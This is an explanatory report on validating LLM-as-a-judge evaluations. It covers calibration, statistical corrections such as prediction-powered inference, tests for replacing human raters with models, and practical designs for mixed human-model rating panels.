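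LLM judges don't always bunch their scores, and correcting bunching doesn't make a judge valid. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 55 scripts of five physics essays each. Without guidance, the models' marks were harsher and more spread out than people's. When the prompt included sample essays with their marks, the models' average moved close to the human average, and their marks became less spread out than people's. The rank correlation with human marks stayed near zero throughout, so a team that checked only the average would have wrongly concluded that the samples had fixed the judge.

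With 55 scripts, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.25, and the human essay marks were also inconsistent. The same models did far better on work with clearer criteria. Their rank correlation with human markers was above 0.6 on structured physics questions and above 0.83 on scientific plots made with code.

### The choice of scale

A project also has to decide whether to ask for marks out of 5, 10 or 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater is harsher or uses a narrower range.

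| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the LLM panel | Agreement between the panels' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

People and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale overall, but its lead over 0 to 100 was small. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), and on a sentence similarity test it was highest on the 0 to 100 scale.

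The low figure for 0 to 10 may be due more to the human raters than to the models. The LLM panel was more reliable on that scale than on any other. Among the human raters, the six women agreed with each other equally well on 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, while reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The men's agreement with the models also fell much more than the women's. A few people using the 0 to 10 scale differently from everyone else could produce this pattern.

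The choice of model and temperature mattered at least as much as the choice of scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for a small Mistral model. On the 0 to 100 scale, Gemini's agreement ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperature settings, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst scales.

Changing the rating scale mid-project is riskier than using the second-best scale from the start. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and checked whether they matched across scales. Agreement averaged about 0.96 on moral choices but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. The sampling temperature was 1, so some of the mismatch is random variation.

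The study doesn't show that fewer steps are better, because raters could use fractions such as 3.7 on every scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes evidence on that point from ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores separated only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10, so an 8 meant much the same as a 6. The 2026 project therefore asked its own judge for a score of 0, 1 or 2.

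### Stated confidence

An LLM judge can output a confidence level with each verdict. If its confidence is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration error groups verdicts by stated confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on the pairs of answers in JudgeBench. These are seven of them.

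| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 |

Most of the models were overconfident, and the weaker ones were generally more so. GPT-4o gave many verdicts with 90 to 100 percent confidence but was right far less often than that.

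The size of the gap is less certain. Random guessing would get half of these pairs right, so a score of 26.9 percent suggests that the researchers counted something else as wrong, perhaps ties or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.309 for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, which corresponds to about 65 percent accuracy. If that figure is closer to the truth, GPT-4o's error would still be large, at about 24 points instead of 39.

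Running the judge repeatedly doesn't give a better measure of its confidence. Tian and colleagues also ran each judge ten times and used the share of runs that gave the winning verdict as its confidence. GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 47.1 points, because a judge that repeats the same mistake across runs gets a high confidence score for it.

Newer models can still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and scored their stated confidence. Two did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses and reports low confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. The test used ordinary questions rather than judging tasks, so the results may not carry over to judging.

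A project can correct overconfidence with a few labelled examples. One method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by a constant T:

corrected confidence = σ(log-odds of stated confidence / T)

With T = 2, a stated confidence of 95 percent becomes 81 percent, but the ranking of verdicts by confidence doesn't change. The project chooses the T that best fits its labels.

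Calibration labels need to come from the task being judged. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summaries and code. A correction fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34 percent of cases, while temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9 percent. Each test used 24 items, so single results are noisy, but the difference between the two rates is large.

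Good calibration would let a judge handle easy cases and pass doubtful ones to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a threshold that keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen limit. When the judge's confidence is low, it first searches the web, and it abstains if its confidence stays low. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that if a judge abstains more often on a system's bad answers, scoring the system on the remaining answers will overstate its quality.

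### Correcting for known error rates

A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce biased average scores. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the correct labels 85 percent of the time can put a system's score up to 15 points too high or too low if all its mistakes go in the same direction. In the worst case, two systems would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that such a judge ranked them correctly.

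When a judge marks answers as right or wrong, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that it calls right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it calls wrong. The answers it calls right are a mixture of truly right ones and wrong ones that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

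true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 calls 60 percent of a chatbot's answers right, the corrected figure is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 percent. If 500 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 450 of the right ones and 150 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the original 60 percent.

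The size and direction of the error depend on how good the chatbot is.

| True share of right answers | Share the judge calls right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

A 70-point difference between the worst and best chatbots shrinks to 42 points in the judge's scores. This happens even though the judge never gives intermediate marks, because its two kinds of error raise the scores of weak chatbots and lower those of strong ones.

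In practice, a project has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and this adds uncertainty. Write p for the observed rate on n answers, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity, which come from m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers that people have labelled. Then

standard error² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the 60 percent comes from 10,000 answers, and people have labelled another 200, finding 100 right and 100 wrong. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 41 to 59 percent. Nearly all of that width comes from the small number of human labels. Without the correction, the interval would be 59 to 61 percent, which is much narrower but excludes the true value.

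The correction works on averages only. It shows that about 150 of every 600 accepted answers are wrong, but it can't tell which ones.

The correction can also use human labels inefficiently. If people judged 200 random answers directly, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way instead of 9, so in this example the LLM judge makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to improve the estimate, assuming it is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. It must be right more than 85 percent of the time when the true rate of right answers is close to 50 percent, and about 89 percent of the time when the true rate is 80 percent.

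None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Inconsistent voting probably explains part of this result. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The correction still removed most of the bias on Arena. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

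### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a simpler way to use the same kind of labels. It measures the judge's error on a small labelled sample and subtracts that error from the judge's result on a large unlabelled one.

Suppose an LLM judge compares a new chatbot with an old one on 10,000 pairs of answers and gives the new one 62 percent of the wins. People also rate 200 of the pairs, chosen at random. On those, the judge gives the new chatbot 61 percent and people give it 55 percent. The judge is 6 points too generous, so

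corrected win rate = 62 + (55 − 61) = 56 percent

The uncertainty has two parts, one for each sample:

standard error² = variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of (person − judge) / 200

The second part depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 36 of the 200 pairs, with only the judge favouring the new chatbot on 24 and only the people favouring it on 12. The variance of the difference is then 0.176, the standard error is 3 points, and the margin is 5.9 points either way. A million verdicts instead of 10,000 would reduce the margin only to 5.8 points, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

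If the judge had disagreed with people on 60 pairs instead of 36, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than the 200 human ratings alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's contribution a weight:

estimate = people's result + weight × (judge on all pairs − judge on the labelled pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts track people's, and here it is about 0.64.

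| Method | Win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 pairs | 62% | ±1.0 |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 55% | ±6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 56% | ±5.9 |
| PPI++ | 55.6% | ±5.4 |

The judge's margin of error is the smallest because it doesn't account for the judge's bias. With PPI++, combining the judge's 10,000 verdicts with the 200 human ratings gives an estimate about as precise as one from 330 human ratings alone.

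Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles the rest of the data, and Lee and colleagues show that its estimate can be biased otherwise. If a chatbot is right half the time, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 marks 60 percent of its answers right. If the labelled answers come from an older, harder test on which only 25 percent were right, the judge marks 45 percent of those right, which is 20 points too many. Subtracting 20 from 60 gives an estimate of 40 percent instead of 50. The misclassification correction still gives 50, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both tests. Harder questions may well change them, so labelling a fresh random sample is safer than using either formula with old labels.

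Very small samples can also make corrections unreliable. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections it compared became unstable below that number. It estimated relationships between variables, which is harder than estimating one average.

Keeping the judge's full score, instead of reducing it to right or wrong, lowers the number of human labels needed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that learning how scores relate to human labels took substantially fewer labels than the misclassification correction, even with a fairly accurate judge. For a fixed number of labels, it recommends running the judge on more unlabelled items. This helps when the unlabelled set is small, but it would gain almost nothing in the 10,000-pair example.

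### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Labelling answers from every system is expensive, so a team may measure the judge's error rates once and use them for all systems. This fails when the judge makes more errors on one system's answers than on another's.

Suppose that chatbots A and B are both right half the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The judge therefore scores A at 60 percent and B at 70 percent. If the team corrects both scores with A's error rates, A gets 50 percent and B gets 67 percent, which widens B's false lead from 10 points to 17. Correcting B's score with B's own error rates would give 50 percent.

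The error grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The smaller J is, the more the division magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Self-preference and bias toward certain styles make a judge's errors differ between systems, so the problem is likely to be common.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case in which two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing.

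| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Misclassification correction, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Misclassification correction, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ ranked the right model higher, but it overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Using the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, led to a similar overestimate of 13.7 points. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor, so the overestimates may have arisen because the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma 3.

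In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the judges' error rates didn't differ clearly between them, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 6 to 9 points. Fiedler therefore treats a similar J for both systems as necessary but not sufficient for applying the same error rates to both. He advises labelling answers from each system, reporting J for each with its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between them.

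*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds limits on the judge's error rates into the estimate. The method can also allow for a judge that does better on some kinds of answers than on others.

### How many labels a judge can save

Better statistics can't get around the limits of the judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for right-or-wrong scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

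1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. This holds however many verdicts the judge gives. In the example of the 10,000 pairs, ρ² is 0.41, so the limit is 1.7.

They then considered a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so using it can at most halve the number of human labels needed. A team that needed 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

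For example, a chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades the answers with 90 percent accuracy, making 100 mistakes. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it must also reject 100 right ones, so only half of its rejections are correct. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44 and the limit is 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would be equally accurate but would save no labels.

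The condition fits the case where developers most want help, when a new model may be better than any available judge. It doesn't hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from 2 to 10. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each might help a little, but it rarely gained more than a factor of two in the researchers' tests.

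The condition also often fails in pairwise comparisons, where a system's score is its win rate. That rate is about 50 percent when two systems are well matched, and most judges agree with people more often than that. The general limit still applies. At a win rate of 50 percent, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions needs more than 85 percent agreement to exceed a factor of two. Lee and colleagues found the same threshold, which is about the highest agreement any judge has reached on MT-Bench with ties dropped.

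The measured savings in expert labels match the theory. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, the best possible savings factor was close to two for some chatbots and never higher. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it was often much lower, and a judge that only marked answers right or wrong exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped slightly. Doubling the value of expert labels is still useful when each one is expensive, but experts are still needed.

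### What the corrections take from the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so the corrected figure estimates what those raters would have said about every item. Suppose a chatbot deserves to win 60 percent of its comparisons, but raters accidentally reverse one verdict in ten. They will pick it as the winner in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of comparisons. A perfect judge would report 60 percent, and the correction would lower that figure to 58.

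Errors that raters share do more damage because they can bias the estimate in either direction. If the raters trust confident answers too readily, the correction introduces the same mistake even when the LLM judge's scores were free of it. If the raters' standards changed during the project, the estimate depends on when they labelled the items. The margin of error doesn't account for these problems, since it measures only how much the estimate would vary with a different sample of items and labels from the same process.

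Disagreement among human raters causes a related problem. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on each label or have a rule for settling disputes. When three raters split two to one, replacing one of the majority could reverse the label and change the judge's measured error rates.

The choice of raters therefore matters more than the choice of formula. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with lay people far more than with experts about medical advice, so a correction based on lay people's labels would have changed little. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any cheap and biased rater, including poorly instructed crowd workers. A project can use the same formulas to correct a large set of crowd ratings with a few hundred expert labels, subject to the same limit on savings.

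## Tests for replacing human raters, and mixed panels

A project that corrects its LLM judge with human labels still has to decide how much of the rating to give the judge. An agreement rate isn't enough to decide this, because 70 percent agreement may be excellent for legal drafting but poor for arithmetic. Two statistical tests compare the judge with the project's own raters instead of using a fixed threshold.

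### The Alternative Annotator Test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model represents a group of human raters about as well as one of its members does. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The researcher leaves out one rater, then compares that rater and the model with the remaining raters. Each one's score on an item is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. Suppose three raters answer A, A and B, and the model answers A. With the third rater left out, the model matches both of the others and the third rater matches neither, so the model scores higher. With the first rater left out, the others answered A and B, so the model and the first rater each match one and tie.

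A tie counts for both sides. Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out rater, and ρ_rater the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. The model wins against that rater if a t-test shows that

ρ_model > ρ_rater − ε

The margin ε allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.

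For example, if the model is ahead on 20 of 100 items, the rater on 22, and they tie on 58, then ρ_model is 0.78 and ρ_rater is 0.80. The gap is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.065. With a margin of 0.2, the gap is 2.8 standard errors inside the limit and the model wins. With a margin of 0.1, it is only 1.2 standard errors inside, which could be due to chance.

The researcher repeats this for every rater. Running several tests makes a win by chance more likely, so the researcher uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to require stronger evidence. With three raters, it lowers the required p-value from 0.05 to between 0.009 and 0.027, depending on how many of the comparisons favor the model. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, or two out of three in this case.

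Because of the margin, a pass shows only that the model is not much worse than one rater. If experts were ahead of a model on 25 percent of items and behind on 10 percent, the gap would be 0.15, and with enough items the model would still pass at a margin of 0.2.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. The table shows how many passed with plain instructions. Two of the models couldn't process images.

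| Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | experts | 2 of 6 |
| Relations between associated words | crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
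| Quality of prompts | skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract pictures | crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | experts | 0 of 6 |

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on SummEval, probably because the examples showed how human raters distribute their scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45 percent of cases.

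No model passed the test on MT-Bench with any prompt, although GPT-4 had agreed with the benchmark's human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. This result is weak evidence against the models because each item had only about two raters, so leaving one out usually meant comparing the model with a single person's opinion.

A model can also pass the test on one part of a task and fail it on another. With the skin photographs, every model passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A clinic that tested only the combined score could miss this.

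### A test without shared raters

Large projects often can't meet the requirement that the same people label every item. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, too few to test the model against any individual rater. The researchers instead used the average of ρ_model across raters, which measures how often the model does at least as well as a person but doesn't establish whether the model can replace human raters.

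Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove the requirement. The team includes all three designers of the earlier test. Their method, AltRA-Test, doesn't need to know who gave which label. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then swaps one of the three for the model's label and computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one. It does this a few hundred times. The mixed panel may be slightly less consistent, up to a limit:

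allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

The mixed panel's alpha must be no more than 0.04 below the human raters' alpha if theirs is 0.6, and no more than 0.01 below if theirs is 0.9. The model passes if the loss stays within the limit in at least 95 percent of the samples.

In simulations where the researchers knew the right answers, with 100 items the test accepted 88 percent of models that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98 percent of the more accurate models.

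One set of real photographs also had known answers, and people got 94 percent of them right. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of these passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on an easy task where people mostly agree.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35 percent. The figure rose to 47 percent when each model used its best prompt, although trying several prompts on the same items gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. Models that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 110 to pass.

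Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human panel had an alpha of 0.90 and the best mixed panel had 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

A model can pass a test against the whole pool of raters and still fail against some groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers drew labels from all the raters. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Running 13 tests gives a model more chances to fail by bad luck, but a project that wants to represent each group still needs to run them.

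AltRA-Test replaces one of three human labels with a model's, and the earlier test compares the model with one person at a time, so neither shows that a model can replace a whole panel. Three runs of one model mostly repeat the same mistakes, whereas two people and a model make mostly different ones.

### A pass when people agree, and when they don't

Researchers already use the Alternative Annotator Test to justify automatic labels. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the labels that GPT-5-mini gave to patterns found inside language models. On one task, labeling patterns as broad or narrow, three people agreed on all 29 items and GPT-5-mini matched them every time. That is good evidence that the labels are sound, although with 29 items the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10 percent.

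The model also passed the test on a task where human raters agreed poorly, deciding whether a pattern concerned meaning or grammar. On 58 items, the human raters had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 with each other. The model's average kappa with them was 0.44, and it won all three comparisons.

A rough calculation shows how the model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. If kappa behaves like a correlation and everyone's errors are independent, then

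person's match with the shared view = √0.29 = 0.54

model's match with the shared view = 0.44 / 0.54 = 0.82

On these assumptions, the model was a much better labeller than any of the three people. But the same kappas could arise if the model and the people relied on the same superficial clue. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its only standard is the raters' own labels.

Passing this test therefore supports replacing one of these human raters with the model, but it doesn't show that the labels are good, because a model can win every comparison even when the task is too vague for anyone's labels to be meaningful.

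Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good. They want researchers to report human agreement alongside the result and, when it is low, to use a margin below 0.1 and label more items. Shafran and colleagues reported human agreement but used a margin of 0.1. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass only when human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using their test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and otherwise improving the instructions or finding better raters first.

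### Items with several defensible ratings

Careful raters with good instructions can still disagree when an item has more than one reasonable reading. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a rater who sees both still has to tick one box. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call such tasks indeterminate and argue that forcing a single answer can lead a project to choose the wrong judge.

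The problem arises when people and models break the tie differently. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic and 30 could be either. People who have to choose call all 30 harmless. Judge A understands every comment as people do but calls the 30 toxic, so it agrees with people on 70 comments. Judge B calls the 30 harmless and misses half of the clearly toxic ones, so it agrees on 95. (These numbers are invented.)

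A project that chose its judge by agreement with people would pick judge B, even though B let through five comments that nobody could defend and judge A gave no indefensible verdicts. Telling judge A to answer "harmless" when in doubt would remove its disagreements with people, but the same instruction wouldn't help judge B recognise toxic comments.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. In their first experiment, which compared five commercial models on toxic comments, the judge chosen in the usual way performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen with their method. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports performance losses of up to 31 percent. These are worst cases, so the typical loss is smaller.

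Both replacement tests normally use single answers, so a model may fail only because it chooses differently from people when several answers seem equally good. A project can check for this by letting people tick several answers on the test items, even if the main task allows only one. Some of those items should have an obvious answer, to catch raters who carelessly tick everything.

### When a few rejected items matter most

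Human checks are sometimes meant to catch rare mistakes, and average agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge does that. Tang and Qu (2026) studied such a case in grammar tests in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. A language model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

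The people who build these tests ask native speakers to confirm which sentence in each pair is better, because some pairs don't work as intended. In one English pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" was supposed to be better than "James is apt to flee from", but only half of the raters thought so. Tang and Qu had three models check 348 English pairs, each of which about 20 people had judged. On 19 of the pairs, at most half of the people chose the intended sentence.

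| Checker, choosing the better sentence | Agreement with the majority of other people | Share of the rejected pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 17% |

The models agreed with the majority slightly more often than a panel of five people did, but missed most of the bad pairs. A program that approved every pair would reach about 94 percent agreement. It would probably pass the standard Alternative Annotator Test, since it would match the majority more often than individual people do. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for tasks where one label is much more common than the others.

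The percentages in the last column are imprecise because they are based on only 19 rejected pairs. The models did better on a larger set in Quebec French, where they found 38 to 46 percent of the rejected pairs and one person found 50 percent.

The models also rejected the wrong pairs. In a stricter check, Tang and Qu had Gemini rate each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. Ten smaller language models, tested on the pairs that people had approved, scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Pairs flagged by one person were harder too, but by only 13.7 points.

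Removing the pairs Gemini flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points on average, while removing the same number at random made no difference. In Quebec French, Gemini's check would have deleted 426 pairs, but people had rejected only 85 of them. Every model scored higher on the remaining pairs than on the version checked by people. The order of the models hardly changed, but the inflated scores made them look closer to mastering the grammar than they were.

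This happens because models' errors are correlated. A checker that has trouble with the same sentences as the models being tested will remove the questions that expose their weaknesses. Tang and Qu repeated the study in Dutch, using methods fixed in advance, and found the same pattern, with a gap of 13.4 points.

### The dispute over search evaluation

Research on search engines depends on people who judge whether a document answers a query, and researchers disagree about whether it still needs them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) presents both sides. Its authors come from universities and companies and hold a range of views.

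The case for using models as judges is mostly practical. People can judge only a small fraction of the documents in a large collection, so test sets mainly cover documents that older search engines found. A new kind of search engine may return good documents that nobody has judged. A model can label those almost instantly, and Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to judge relevance for Bing. Some researchers have concluded from a recent round of the TREC evaluations that models could replace the human assessors.

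Ian Soboroff objects that using a model's judgments as the correct answers means "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". If a search engine returns a relevant document that the model judges irrelevant, the engine is marked down even though it was right. The same can happen with human assessors, but a search engine is supposed to satisfy people, so disagreeing with them is more likely to be a real fault.

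The other objection is circularity, because developers can build the judge, or something similar to it, into the search engine being judged. Dietz and colleagues tested this by using an LLM judge called Umbrela to reorder the results of systems submitted to TREC in 2024. Human assessors found the reordered results better. But when Umbrela also did the scoring, it disagreed with people about which of two systems was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. Umbrela scored twelve systems above 0.95 out of 1, while people scored them between 0.68 and 0.72.

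This experiment is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it supports a narrower conclusion than either side's. Models can do much of the labelling when the systems being compared don't use the judge or a closely related model. When they do, the judge's scores are a poor measure of quality, and only human raters can show how large the error is. Developers now use language models throughout their search engines, so systems that don't overlap with the judge are probably becoming rarer. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model for evaluation, but its training data may still overlap with that of the models in the search engines.

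### Ofqual's rule on exam marks

Some decisions need a person for reasons that agreement tests don't cover. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, states in *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its current rules, which require human judgement in marking decisions. Ofqual also describes AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

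Ofqual is concerned about inaccuracy and about bias against some groups of students, both of which better models could reduce. Its argument about appeals is harder to answer with statistics, because students can challenge a mark and a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose the mark. Students have also worked for years on the understanding that a trained examiner will read their answers.

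The rule still allows some uses of AI in marking. Ofqual sees promise in using it to train new markers and to check human markers' work, as long as there is evidence for the particular subject. For example, a model could flag scripts where its mark differs sharply from the examiner's, for a second examiner to read. No More Marking's advice to leave 90 percent of judgements to AI concerns schools' own writing assessments.

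### Building a mixed panel

A project combining people and models can start with a pilot in which at least three people independently label about 100 random items. The pilot measures how well people agree and provides the data for a replacement test. The raters shouldn't see the model's verdicts first. Dietz and colleagues warn that people who trust a model's labels start to approve them without much thought, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy.

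After the pilot, human labels are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be serious. Good candidates are items the judge flags as bad, items on which different judges disagree, and pairs whose verdict changes with the order of the answers. But people also need to check a random sample of the items that look fine, because a confident judge can be wrong and the models in the grammar study approved most of the bad pairs.

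Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 chatbot answers as harmful and the project can pay for 800 human checks. People could check all 500 flagged answers and a random 300 of the 9,500 that the judge accepted. If 2 percent of the accepted answers are harmful, the sample will contain about six of them. Each represents about 32 accepted answers, so the project would estimate that the judge missed about 190 harmful answers. The 95 percent interval is wide, from about 70 to 410, but checking only the flagged answers would reveal none of the missed ones.

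Checks chosen this way contain far too many flagged answers to be treated as a random sample in the correction formulas. The project has to weight them, as in this example, or keep a separate random sample for the correction.

In pairwise comparisons, each system should appear first in half of its pairs, whether people or models are judging. The project should assign the order at random so that raters can't learn a pattern.

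Showing raters some items again without telling them, some later in the same session and others weeks later, helps separate momentary slips from changes in standards. With 80 repeats and 80 percent self-agreement, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but not to rank raters who differ by a few points. The model should judge the same repeats.

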